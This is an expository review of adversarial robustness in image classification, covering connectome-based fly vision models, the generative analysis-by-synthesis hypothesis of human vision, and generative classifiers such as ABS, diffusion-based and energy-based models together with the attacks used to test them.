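A study of motion vision tests continuous input more closely, though it doesn't test embodied learning. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) trained the same feedforward network with 2, 5 or 10 video frames as input. The networks with 5 or 10 frames were more robust than the one with 2 to every kind of common damage, such as flicker and fog, and to most perturbations overall.

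### Wiring copied from a fly

That study mainly examined FlyNet, a network whose connections follow the connectome, or wiring diagram, of a fruit fly's visual system. It has 45,669 model neurons and about 1.5 million connections, but training adjusts only 734 parameters. FlyNet learned to estimate motion in video, and a small added network used its activity to predict whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. The study tests whether biological wiring is enough to make a network robust, but its results bear only indirectly on human object recognition because neither task involves classifying objects.

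Garcia-Duran and colleagues attacked FlyNet by changing the texture of the approaching object. They compared it with two networks that also update their activity continuously but lack the fly's detailed wiring. One had about five times as many connections as FlyNet, and the other had the same number. All three were robust to common damage, but FlyNet was the least robust under every adversarial attack.

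No single property explained the ranking. FlyNet combines information over the shortest distances and has the fewest parameters, either of which might make it easier to fool. The number of connections cannot be the whole reason, since a network with the same number was more robust. That network also had over 1.5 million parameters and extra training, and the researchers tested only one trained copy of each design. Because of its sparse wiring, FlyNet needed little computation to run, but the comparison network with equally few connections needed just as little.

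Other mechanisms helped only in some conditions. Pooling information across the whole scene made a feedforward network more robust to flicker and to noise on the frames, but less robust to fog and adversarial textures. In RAFT, a standard motion-estimation network, 12 rounds of recurrent processing protected better against white-box attacks than one or six rounds, but made no difference against transferred attacks or an attack that estimated gradients from queries. This pattern may indicate gradient masking. In versions of RAFT trained on the same coarse input as FlyNet, extra rounds had little or inconsistent effect.

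The attacks on FlyNet exploited a calculation that real flies are thought to use. A motion detector can compare brightness at two neighbouring points, i nearer the centre of view and j further out:

g = average of [ Cᵢ(t − τ) · Cⱼ(t) − Cⱼ(t − τ) · Cᵢ(t) ]

C is brightness relative to the average, t is time and τ is a short delay. If a bright spot moves outwards from i to j, then Cᵢ(t − τ) = 1 and Cⱼ(t) = 1, the other two values are zero, and g = 1. A positive g means the object is expanding in view, as an approaching object does. If the spot turns dark as it moves, Cⱼ(t) = −1 and g = −1, which signals motion in the wrong direction. This is the reverse-phi illusion, which makes real flies turn the wrong way.

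Adversarial textures reversed g. Garcia-Duran and colleagues then optimised a texture to lower g without using FlyNet, and FlyNet's estimated probability of a collision fell to about 0.3. When they raised g instead, the probability stayed above 0.8. FlyNet appears to have inherited this weakness from the biology it copies.

Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, attacked the same fly model differently, by altering moving stripes until its output indicated the opposite direction. For stripes of moderate contrast, the change had to be 23% to 27% of the contrast, about twice what a convolutional network with the same number of adjustable values needed. Larger convolutional networks needed 19% to 21%, which closed most of the gap. Dhawan does not attribute the remaining difference to the wiring, because the fly model also had recurrent connections and a different training schedule.

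## The argument for checking a label against a generated image

Uneven sampling, noisy neurons and copied wiring all change how a network arrives at a label, but none of them lets it compare the label with the picture afterwards. According to the generative hypothesis, people make such a comparison and ordinary classifiers do not, which is part of the reason people are harder to fool. The argument rests on four premises:

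1. A feedforward classifier learns which label to give but not how objects produce images, so it can be confident about a picture that no object of that class would produce.
2. The brain has a generative model, meaning knowledge of how objects, lighting and viewpoint produce images.
3. During recognition, feedback connections carry this model's predictions to earlier visual areas, and a mismatch with the image changes the interpretation.
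4. A small perturbation leaves the true class as a good explanation of the image and does not turn the wrong class into one.

If all four claims are true, a network with generative feedback should reject or correct many of the wrong labels that attackers can now cause. Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images are good evidence that classifiers can label images with high confidence even when the images show no recognizable object. The claims about the brain are more contested.

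### From Helmholtz to predictive coding

In 1867 the German physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people see whatever objects would have to be present to produce the impression on their nerves. Peters, DiCarlo and colleagues (2024), in *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?*, point out that this makes perception a form of imagination. About half of the paper's thirteen authors come from this tradition, and the rest come from the rival one, which treats vision as a direct mapping from the image to what the viewer needs to know.

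Hinton, Dayan and colleagues (1995), in *The "Wake-Sleep" Algorithm for Unsupervised Neural Networks*, turned Helmholtz's idea into a way of training a network, which they called a Helmholtz machine. Its recognition connections run upwards from the image through several hidden layers, and its generative connections run back down. Training alternates between two phases:

- **Wake:** The recognition connections turn a real image into activity in each hidden layer. The computer then adjusts the generative connections so that each layer better predicts the activity in the layer below.
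- **Sleep:** The generative connections run on their own from the top layer down and produce an invented image. Because the computer knows which hidden activity produced this image, it can adjust the recognition connections to recover that activity.

Every unit is either on (s = 1) or off (s = 0). In the wake phase, the generative connection from unit k to unit j in the layer below changes by

Δw = η · s_k · (s_j − p_j)

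where p_j is the probability that the generative connections gave to unit j being on, and η is a small constant. The connection therefore changes only when unit k is on, and in proportion to the error in the prediction.

Neither phase needs labels. To classify handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues trained a separate network on each digit and gave each new image the label of the network that described it in the fewest bits. A shorter description corresponds to a higher probability, so this approximates choosing the class with the highest p(x | y). The error rate was 4.8%, compared with at least 5.6% for an ordinary supervised network, even though they tuned that network's settings on the test images.

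The Helmholtz machine used its generative connections to learn and to score images, but they did not change its hidden activity while it was recognising one. They do in predictive coding, a theory that Rao and Ballard put forward in 1999 and that Peters and colleagues list among the generative accounts of the primary visual cortex. In this theory, each level of the visual system sends a prediction to the level below, which returns only the error. The higher level then corrects its estimate r of what caused the image. In simplified form, with weights U and a step size k,

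r ← r + k · Uᵀ(x − Ur)

Suppose an image has two pixels, x = (3, 6), and a single cause with U = (1, 2). If r starts at 1, the prediction is (1, 2) and the error is (2, 4). With k = 0.1, r rises to 2, then to 2.5, and approaches 3, where the prediction matches the image.

Rao and Ballard used the theory to explain why some neurons respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a longer one. Short edges in photographs are usually part of longer edges, so a higher level predicts the long bar well and the short bar badly. A neuron that signals the error should therefore respond more to the short bar. Units in their simulated network behaved this way after training on photographs, and most stopped when the researchers disconnected the feedback. So predictive feedback could produce the effect, although other circuits might too.

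*Vision as Bayesian inference* (Yuille and Kersten, 2006) describes a broader strategy called analysis by synthesis. Simple cues such as edges suggest what an object might be, and the system compares each suggestion with the image. In one example, the edges suggest an E, an F or a set of parallel bars, and the system chooses F because it accounts for almost all of the edges. The paper allows the system to skip this comparison when the cues are strong enough, which would explain how people recognise some things so quickly. A defence against adversarial examples could not skip it, because they often produce very confident wrong labels.

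### Confidence without a good explanation

Bayes' rule shows how a label can be nearly certain even when it explains the image badly. Suppose that a picture has a likelihood p(x | y) of 10⁻⁹ under "cat" and 10⁻¹² under "dog", and that the two animals are equally common. Then

p(cat | x) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.5) / (10⁻⁹ × 0.5 + 10⁻¹² × 0.5) = 0.999

The table compares this picture with two others on an invented scale where an ordinary photograph of a cat has a likelihood of 10⁻³ under "cat".

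| Picture | Likelihood under "cat" | Likelihood under "dog" | Probability of "cat" | Overall p(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ | 99.9999% | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Ambiguous | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 50% | 10⁻³ |
| Fits neither class | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 99.9% | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The probability of "cat" depends only on the ratio of the two likelihoods, so it is almost the same for the ordinary cat and for the picture that fits neither class. Their values in the last column differ by a factor of a million. Unlike a discriminative classifier, a generative classifier calculates these values, but the difference is lost if the classifier reports only the most probable label.

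Generating an image for each label and comparing it with the input could expose a classifier's mistake on a typical adversarial example. The original object is the only good explanation for such an image, yet the classifier is confident of something else. The comparison would not resolve an ambiguous image that matches a cat and a dog equally well, and the classifier should be unsure about that image because it has more than one good explanation.

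Tanay and Griffin's two-number example shows how the check could work. The visible value x₁ is −1 or +1, and an attacker fools the tilted classifier by moving x₂ far outside its usual range. A generative model that has learned this range would assign the altered image a low probability under both classes, but the probability would still be higher under the correct class because of x₁. The model could therefore detect the attack and keep the right label.

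The check can also fail when the generative model is accurate. In the example based on Ilyas and colleagues' work, x₂ is +0.001 for one class and −0.001 for the other, and the attacker reverses it. Suppose the model's standard deviation is 0.3 for x₁ and 0.0001 for x₂. Under the correct class, x₂ is 20 standard deviations from its expected value. Under the wrong class, x₁ is 6.7 standard deviations from its expected value, so the image is about 10⁷⁷ times more likely under the wrong class. If the model instead allows for noise of 0.01 in x₂, the image is much more likely under the correct class. A generative classifier therefore resists this attack only if it treats faint patterns as noise, and a model that fits its training images as closely as possible may not do so.

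Real likelihoods are also hard to interpret on their own. Hinton and colleagues needed an average of 33.8 bits to describe an image of a digit made of 8 by 8 black or white pixels, which corresponds to a probability of about one in 15 billion. A low likelihood is a warning only if ordinary images of the same kind score much higher.

### Pictures with more than one explanation

Much of the case for a generative model in the brain comes from ambiguous images. In the duck-rabbit drawing, the same two long shapes can be a duck's bill or a rabbit's ears. If both animals explain the lines equally well, a pond in the background that made a duck nine times as likely as a rabbit would raise the probability of "duck" from 50% to 90%. The same ninefold shift towards "dog" would lower the probability of "cat" only from 99.9% to 99.1% for the picture that fits neither class. Context can therefore settle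 an ambiguous image but may do little to correct a confident error.

Mooney images reduce a scene to pure black and white, which removes most of its contours and texture, yet people often see solid objects in them. Yuille and Kersten discuss a similar picture of a Dalmatian among black patches. People seeing the picture for the first time take a long time to find the dog, while those who know the dog is there see it at once. Both groups look at the same picture, so what people already know must affect how they interpret it.

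If the strokes of a letter B have gaps, the picture could show a partly hidden B or a set of separate fragments. A visible black bar across the gaps makes the B more likely, because separate fragments would have to line up with the bar by chance. Without a visible bar, separate fragments are the better explanation. This is called explaining away, because once the bar accounts for the gaps, the gaps are no longer evidence against the letter. In another of Yuille and Kersten's examples, a face detector finds faces in the bark of a tree, and the system rejects them because a model of the bark explains the same pixels better.

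The Helmholtz machine's recognition connections set each unit in a layer independently, so they cannot represent competition between causes, where either of two causes would explain the image but both together are unlikely. Two-way signals between causes and image could represent it, which is one reason to expect feedback to help.

However, a discriminative network with rich enough features might also learn to handle such pictures. Peters and colleagues describe a study of objects draped in cloth that compared several models with people. A hybrid model, which applied a physical simulation of cloth to features from a discriminative network, matched people better than purely discriminative or purely generative models did.

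Even if people use a generative model to interpret hard pictures, they may not need it to resist attacks. A picture of a panda with a faint perturbation does not look ambiguous to a person, so an early stage of vision might filter out the perturbation before any feedback arrives.

### Feedback connections and late recognition

The visual cortex has many connections that could carry predictions. According to Peters and colleagues, about two-thirds of all possible pairs of visual areas are connected, usually in both directions and with similar densities. Neurons within each area also connect to one another. Activity can therefore keep changing after the first signals from the eyes have passed through.

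To find out whether recognition depends on this later activity, Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) looked for pictures that monkeys and people recognise but a feedforward network does not. They showed 88 people and two macaques 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, each for a tenth of a second, and compared their answers with AlexNet's. Some objects were partly hidden, and others appeared at unusual angles against cluttered backgrounds. The monkeys did much better than AlexNet on 266 "challenge" images and about equally well on 149 "control" images.

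Kar and colleagues recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. For every 10-millisecond interval, they trained a linear classifier to identify the object from the recorded activity. They noted when the classifiers first matched the monkeys' accuracy. The median time was 115 milliseconds for the control images and 145 for the challenge images.

The neurons began responding to both groups at almost the same moment, so slow signals from the eye cannot explain the 30-millisecond delay. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after the researchers equalised the brightness, contrast and spatial frequencies of the images. A delay also appeared when the monkeys had no task to perform, and in two monkeys that had never learned the task. AlexNet's features explained about 44% of the predictable variation in the early responses, but less than 20% in the later ones.

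A second line of evidence comes from masks, which researchers think interrupt recurrent processing but leave most of the first feedforward pass intact. Masks impaired recognition of the challenge images more than recognition of the control images when the pictures were shown for 34 to 167 milliseconds, but not when they were shown for 267 milliseconds.

People show a similar pattern. Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, analysed answers from 218 people who saw objects for 50 milliseconds. Some of the objects were cluttered, scrambled or partly covered. Masks reduced accuracy for the harder kinds of alteration but had no significant effect on the easier ones. The longer people took to name objects with a given kind of alteration, the more masks disrupted their answers (a correlation of 0.92). In brain recordings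 reported in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* (2018), shorter viewing made the first wave of activity peak earlier but made information about the object's category peak later. This suggests that the brain needed more recurrent processing when the first signals were cut short.

These findings are strong evidence that recurrent activity helps with difficult pictures. None of the pictures was an adversarial example, so the experiments do not show that the same activity protects people from attacks.

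### Other explanations for feedback and delay

A recurrent network need not be generative, since one trained only on labels can repeat its calculations to improve an answer without predicting an image. Feedback in the brain could also direct attention or guide learning. Conversely, a feedforward network can in principle approximate the results of a generative model. Peters and colleagues, including James DiCarlo, who worked on the monkey experiment, consider it unclear whether the recurrent models that best match the monkey data are generative or discriminative.

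The late responses may simply reflect more steps of processing. Kar and colleagues found that feedforward networks with more than 20 layers predicted these responses better than AlexNet and similar eight-layer networks. CORnet, a recurrent network with loops inside individual areas, also predicted them better. Running a loop several times is equivalent to stacking copies of the same layer, so these results support the idea that the late responses involve extra processing, but they don't show that this processing includes predictions of the image.

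Recurrence has not made artificial networks noticeably more human either. Maniquet and colleagues tested fifteen networks, some with feedback between layers, on their altered pictures. Larger networks were more accurate, but recurrence made no significant difference once they accounted for size. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones matched people's pattern of confusions less well. The researchers had trained all of these networks to give labels, so the comparison is evidence against recurrence in general as a remedy but does not test generative feedback.

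Another difficulty for the generative account is that people recognize pictures so quickly that they have little time for repeated comparisons. They can classify a picture within 150 to 200 milliseconds, and can extract its gist from a glimpse of as little as 13 milliseconds followed by a mask. Supporters of the account reply that a clear picture needs little help from feedback. But adversarial examples usually look clear to people, so if the supporters are right, feedback probably contributes little to people's resistance. Experiments on viewing time do not settle whether feedback helps, since Elsayed and colleagues' perturbations influenced people in very brief glimpses, but longer viewing made little difference to Gaziv and colleagues' results.

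People can also see normally with aphantasia, the inability to form mental images. Seeing therefore does not require conscious imagery, although the brain might still generate predictions unconsciously. If it does, those predictions apparently do not use some of what the viewer explicitly knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines appear to differ in length, and they still look different after the viewer has measured them.

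### What the hypothesis predicts

The first test is whether the correct label leads to a better reconstruction than a wrong one. Let d(y) be the distance from an image to the closest picture that a generative model can produce for class y. If the classifier labels an altered image of a cat as a dog, d(cat) should still be smaller than d(dog).

Geometry gives this prediction some support. A perturbation of length ε can change the distance between the input and each class's closest reconstruction by at most ε. If the correct class is closer than every other class by more than 2ε, no perturbation within the budget can change which class gives the best reconstruction. For a 224 by 224 image and an L∞ budget of 4/255, 2ε is about 12, while two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart. However, a flexible model might generate an image very close to the cat photograph even when given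 the label "dog", which would shrink the gap. The guarantee also requires finding the closest image for every class, and an attacker may be able to mislead that search.

If feedback corrects mistakes, more rounds of it should also help with hard images, and the attacker's label should lose support as the predictions reach earlier layers. An experiment would need to compare the feedback network with a feedforward network that has as many parameters and processing steps, since size and depth can produce similar gains. It should also include a recurrent network that does not generate images, because an improvement could come from the extra processing alone.

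Finally, an attack that gets past a reliable check should have to change what the picture shows. To pass as a dog, an altered picture of a cat would need a dog's muzzle or ears, and people should start to see a dog too. Researchers could test this by attacking the whole system, including the generative model, and asking people to label the results. They would need to compare it with an adversarially trained network, because perturbations designed to fool such networks change what people see even without generative feedback.

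## Classifiers that ask how well each class explains the image

A generative classifier estimates how probable an image is under each class and picks the class that makes the image most probable. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues attacked an early one, and it misclassified almost every altered digit. Later ones use much better generative models, and some have resisted attack, at least on simple images.

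### One generative model per digit

*Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) introduced ABS, short for analysis by synthesis, a classifier with a separately trained generative model for each of the ten digits. Each model is a variational autoencoder, which has two networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers z, which might describe a digit's slant or the thickness of its strokes. The decoder G turns such a list back into an image. Training rewards accurate reconstructions and keeps the lists close to a standard normal distribution, so a list drawn at random from that distribution usually decodes into a plausible digit.

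An attacker could fool the encoder like any other network, so ABS uses it only during training. To classify an image x, the computer tries 8,000 random lists for each digit, takes the best one and improves it with 50 gradient steps. The score for class c is

ℓ_c(x) = max_z [ −‖x − G_c(z)‖² / (2σ²) − D(z) ]

The first term penalises differences between the image and its reconstruction, and σ sets how much pixel noise the model allows. D(z) penalises unusual lists. Apart from a constant, the score approximates a lower bound on log p(x | c).

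A small perturbation can change the image's distance to each reconstruction only slightly, so Schott and colleagues could calculate, for each test image, a perturbation size guaranteed not to change the classification. This size averaged 0.69 in L2 distance, but the guarantee assumes that the search always finds the best list.

They also changed the softmax so that an image that fits no digit gets a low confidence:

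p(c | x) = (exp(αℓ_c) + η) / Σ_k (exp(αℓ_k) + η)

The constant α scales the scores, and η is a small positive number. In the earlier cat-and-dog example, the picture that fitted neither class had likelihoods of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹², and Bayes' rule gave it a 99.9% probability of being a cat. Adding η = 10⁻⁵ to both likelihoods lowers this to 50%, while the ordinary cat still scores 99%.

The search makes it hard to compute gradients through ABS, so Schott and colleagues estimated gradients numerically and ran attacks that need only the predicted label. They also designed an attack for ABS that moves the image in 1% steps towards the best reconstruction from the strongest wrong class. The table counts an image as correct only if the model classified it correctly under every attack. In the last column, the attacker could change 12 pixels by any amount.

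| Digit classifier | Clean | L2 budget 1.5 | L∞ budget 0.3 | 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.1% | 8% | 0% | 19% |
| Ordinary network, pixels rounded to black or white | 98.5% | 3% | 64% | 38% |
| Adversarially trained network (Mądry and colleagues) | 98.8% | 35% | 88% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 80% | 8% | 78% |
| ABS, pixels rounded to black or white | 99.0% | 39% | 77% | 82% |

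The adversarially trained network does best against the L∞ perturbations it was trained on, beating both versions of ABS, and worst when the attacker changes a few pixels. Rounding the pixels raises an ordinary network's accuracy under L∞ attack from 0% to 64%, so it probably explains much of the rounded ABS's 77%. The strongest evidence for the generative approach is the 80% that ABS without rounding scores against L2 attacks.

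The pictures that fooled ABS also support the idea. Most looked partway between the original digit and the wrong one, so the attacks had partly changed what the pictures showed. When the researchers altered random noise to raise a classifier's confidence above 90%, the ordinary and adversarially trained networks both reached that level on unrecognisable images, but ABS did not.

### A faster version and its retest

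Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, replaced the long search with ten random samples of z per class, drawn with the help of the encoder. They compared several ways of connecting the image x, the label y and the hidden list z. In the version that was usually the most robust, z produces both the image and the label:

p(x, y, z) = p(z) · p(y | z) · p(x | z)

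They added a detector that rejects images with unusually low likelihoods or untypical class probabilities.

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma tested natural images mainly on a two-class task, telling aeroplanes from frogs, because two of their purely generative versions classified fewer than half of the clean images correctly on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. On the two-class task, the best version scored 83.9% under projected gradient descent at an L∞ budget of 0.05, or about 13/255. On digits at a budget of 0.3, it scored about 30% under the same attack, but only 5% under a variant with momentum. For the full CIFAR-10 task, they applied the generative model to the internal features of VGG16, an ordinary classifier, instead of to the pixels, which raised clean accuracy to about 90%. Attacks that did not use the classifier's gradients worked less well than those that did, so the researchers thought gradient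 masking was unlikely.

Tramèr and colleagues retested the defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They noticed that each class score combined four terms: the error in reconstructing the image, the error in predicting the label from z, and two terms for how probable z was. Only the label term differed much between classes. By attacking that term alone and averaging over 100 samples of z, they reduced accuracy to below 5% on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.3 and 8/255 respectively.

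The detector caught only 20% of these attacks on MNIST and 10% on CIFAR-10. A simpler attack on the CIFAR-10 version fooled both the classifier and the detector every time. The attack altered an image until its VGG16 features matched those of a clean image from another class, so the generative model received features that looked normal.

The defence therefore relied mostly on p(y | z), a small discriminative classifier inside the generative one. How well each class explained the image hardly affected the label. The retest refutes this defence, but it is weaker evidence against ABS, which contains no such discriminative classifier. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether their attacks would work on ABS.

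### Background detail outweighs the label

ABS did not extend easily to photographs. In a preliminary test, it classified only 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification* (2020) observed that researchers had used generative classifiers only on very simple datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR.

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, traced the difficulty to the way these models learn. Training usually minimises

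−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x)

The training loss, measured in bits, is the length of the shortest description of the image and its label. A model that ignores the label and gives ten classes equal probability needs log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to describe the label. A typical model needs about 3.5 bits for each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, or more than 10,000 bits for the whole image. Predicting the label correctly reduces the total by at most 0.03%, so modelling grass, sky and fur better can reduce the loss far more.

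The experiments used a flow model, which converts an image into a list of numbers by reversible steps and can therefore calculate the image's likelihood exactly. Each class had its own normal distribution over these lists. Trained on likelihood alone, the model classified 56.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Adding a classification loss raised this to 83.2% but slightly increased the average number of bits needed to describe each value in an image, from 3.47 to 3.54.

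The same imbalance makes it hard to detect a wrong label. To assign 99.999% probability to one class out of ten, a model must rate that class about 900,000 times as likely as each of the others. This difference is only 20 bits, much less than the variation in likelihood from one photograph to the next. The model therefore still assigns an ordinary likelihood to an image paired with the wrong label.

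Fetaya and colleagues next blended pairs of images from different classes. A good generative model should assign a low probability to an equal mixture of a cat and a lorry. On MNIST, likelihood dropped for blends of two digits, and every blend passed as a real image for only 0.5% of pairs. On CIFAR-10, every blend passed, and the blends had a slightly higher average likelihood than the photographs.

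An attacker can exploit this with the boundary attack, which starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the image under attack while the classifier still gives the wrong label. Fetaya and colleagues also required each step to get past the detector. On CIFAR-10 the attack always succeeded with an L2 perturbation of at most 0.13, but on MNIST it never succeeded within 1.5. A gradient-based attack on the same CIFAR-10 models succeeded at most 6% of the time, so testing with that attack alone would have made them look robust.

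To find the cause, they pasted MNIST digits onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but it again assigned blends as high a likelihood as real images. Telling the digits apart was almost the same task as before, so the complicated backgrounds must have caused the failure.

### High likelihoods for unfamiliar images

Likelihood can also mislead when an image belongs to none of the classes. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a flow model on CIFAR-10 and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers, encoding them in 2.39 bits per value compared with 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 images, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. Variational autoencoders and a model that predicts pixels one at a time showed the same effect. However,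 a flow model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images.

Part of the explanation is that house-number images vary less. A normal distribution shows why this matters. Its density is highest at the average, even in 3,072 dimensions, where almost no samples fall near the average. A dull image close to the average can therefore have a higher likelihood than any photograph in the training set.

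This undermines detectors more than labels, because labels depend only on how the classes compare. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma suggested also rejecting images whose likelihood is unusually high. But an attacker who knows both limits could aim for a likelihood between them.

Better training would not necessarily solve the problem either. Fetaya and colleagues proved that a generative classifier can be almost perfect and still have adversarial examples that no likelihood threshold detects. Their construction uses two classes of points in a high-dimensional space. For example, suppose that in 3,072 dimensions, almost all of class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.01, and one point in a million lies within radius 1. Class B lies far outside the shell, except for one point in a billion that also lies within radius 1. A point within radius 1 is therefore 1,000 times as likely to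 belong to A as to B.

A model could describe B exactly but spread A evenly over the shell and its interior. This would be nearly right, because the interior holds only about one part in 2 × 10¹³ of that volume. Only one point in two million falls where the model is wrong, but for points inside, the model favours B by about 19,000 to 1. An attacker can move any A point from the shell to the inside with a change of at most 0.01, which flips the label and raises the likelihood. Photographs may not be arranged like this, but the proof rules out a general guarantee.

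### Comparing errors in predicted noise

Diffusion models overcame the problem of low accuracy on clean photographs. Many accept a label or caption as a guide. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, turned such models into classifiers without further training. The method has four steps:

1. Mix the image x with random noise n to give x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n, where a falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level t rises.
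2. For each label c, have the model predict the noise in x_t, given that label.
3. Record the squared difference between the predicted noise and the noise actually added.
4. Repeat with other noise samples and levels, and choose the label with the smallest average error.

If the picture shows a cat, the caption "a photo of a cat" should help the model separate the cat from the noise, while "a photo of a lorry" should mislead it. The method is also an approximation to Bayes' rule. Apart from a constant, the average error with its sign reversed serves as an estimate of log p(x | c), so with equally common classes

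p(c | x) ≈ exp(−error_c) / Σ_k exp(−error_k)

The errors depend much more on the noise sample than on the label. Suppose that "Samoyed" and "Great Pyrenees", two breeds of white dog, have errors of 101 and 100 with one sample and 141 and 140 with another. Great Pyrenees has the lower error on both. But if each label had its own sample, Samoyed might get 101 and Great Pyrenees 140, and the classifier would choose Samoyed only because of the noise. Using the same noise for every label removes this problem. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Clark and Jaini, 2023) found that this reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of about 100. Dropping implausible labels early saved another factor of 8 to 10.

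Even so, the method is slow. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues needed 18 seconds to identify the breed of one pet on a single graphics processor. An ImageNet photograph, with 1,000 possible labels, took about 1,000 seconds to classify at full resolution.

A diffusion model trained only on ImageNet was accurate for a generative classifier. It labelled 79.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 77.7% for ResNet-101 and 81.2% for a vision transformer. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that ResNet-50 gets wrong, the diffusion classifier scored 30.2% and the best comparison network scored 20.8%. Its lead may partly reflect how researchers chose those photographs, since its mistakes probably overlap less with ResNet-50's than the other networks' mistakes do. It had no such advantage on two other collections of unfamiliar photographs.

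*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) reported clear advantages for generative classifiers when test images differ from the training images in realistic ways. It also found that these classifiers favour features with low variance, which could help or harm them under attack. A feature that hardly varies within a class is a dependable cue on natural images, but if it is also faint, like x₂ in the earlier examples, an attacker can reverse it with a tiny change.

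### Robust and certified accuracy

None of those tests involved an attacker. *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (Chen and colleagues, 2023) developed a version to resist attacks, which first adjusts the image to make it more likely under the diffusion model and then compares the classes. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 75.67% without adversarial training, slightly above the 73.71% of the best adversarially trained network on RobustBench.

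The two figures are not directly comparable because the diffusion classifier uses random noise and optimises each image before labelling it, and RobustBench excludes defences that do either. The classifier is also hard to test because an attacker has to repeat the whole comparison at every step, which takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues note that this has limited full evaluations on ImageNet.

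A certificate avoids the dependence on any particular attack. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, proved a fixed limit on how quickly a diffusion classifier's output can change as the image changes. To get a stronger guarantee, they adapted the classifier to images with added Gaussian noise, which allows the use of randomised smoothing. In this technique, the computer classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. If the winning label has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation with an L2 length below

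r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 97.7%, for example, r is 0.5. The computer can only estimate p from a finite number of votes, so in practice the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty.

On CIFAR-10, Chen, Dong and colleagues certified more than 80% of images at an L2 budget of 0.25 and more than 70% at 0.5. Ilyas and colleagues' adversarially trained network scored 70.90% at 0.5, but that is an upper bound on its robust accuracy, while the certified figure is a lower bound. The certificate is the best evidence that a likelihood-based classifier can be robust on photographs. But it covers only small perturbations. The usual L∞ budget of 8/255 allows an L2 change of up to 1.7, more than three times the larger certified budget.

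### A model of images inside an ordinary classifier

Even a discriminative classifier can serve as a generative model, because softmax ignores part of what the class scores contain. Scores of 2 and 1 give probabilities of 73% and 27%, and so do scores of 12 and 11. Grathwohl and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model and You Should Treat it Like One*, used the overall level of the scores to represent how probable the image is. Their joint energy model defines

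p(x, c) = exp(z_c(x)) / Z

where z_c is the score for class c, and Z is the total over all classes and all possible images. Adding up the classes gives

p(x) = Σ_c exp(z_c(x)) / Z

Dividing the first formula by the second cancels Z and leaves the ordinary softmax for p(c | x). Any classifier of this form therefore implies a distribution over images, although ordinary training does nothing to make that distribution realistic. In the example, the image with scores of 12 and 11 would be about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as probable as the other.

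To make the distribution realistic, training maximises log p(c | x) + log p(x). The first term is the usual classification objective. The second contains Z, which is far too large a sum to compute, but its gradient can be estimated from samples. With the energy defined as E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c(x)), the gradient with respect to the weights θ is

∇_θ log p(x) = −∇_θ E(x) + average of ∇_θ E(x′)

The average is over images x′ drawn from the model. Each update lowers the energy of real photographs and raises the energy of images to which the model currently assigns high probability. To draw x′, the computer starts with noise and repeatedly moves the image in the direction that lowers its energy, adding a little new noise each time. This is slow, and training can become unstable.

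### Why robust classifiers can generate images

Drawing a sample this way closely resembles a targeted attack, which also follows the gradient to raise a class score. The result usually looks like static with an ordinary classifier, but it can look like an image of the target class with an adversarially trained one, even though nobody trained the network to generate images.

The loss that an attacker raises can be written with the same energy:

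−log p(y | x) = −z_y(x) − E(x)

The attacker can lower the correct class's score z_y or lower the energy by raising the scores of other classes. Adversarial training finds nearby images where this works and corrects the scores there. A joint energy model does something similar when it raises the energy of its own samples. Zhu and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* that adversarial training makes the energy low and flat around real images. Faint static then has little effect on the scores, so raising a class score requires adding visible features such as ears or wheels.

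*Generative Robust Classification* (Yin, 2022) built a generative classifier on this connection. For each CIFAR-10 class k, a separate network d_k learned to tell clean images of that class from images of other classes that an attacker had altered to resemble it. Yin treats d_k(x) as an estimate of log p(x | k) up to an unknown constant. The classifier picks the class with the largest d_k(x) + c_k, where c_k is a constant learned from data. These learned constants hardly affected accuracy.

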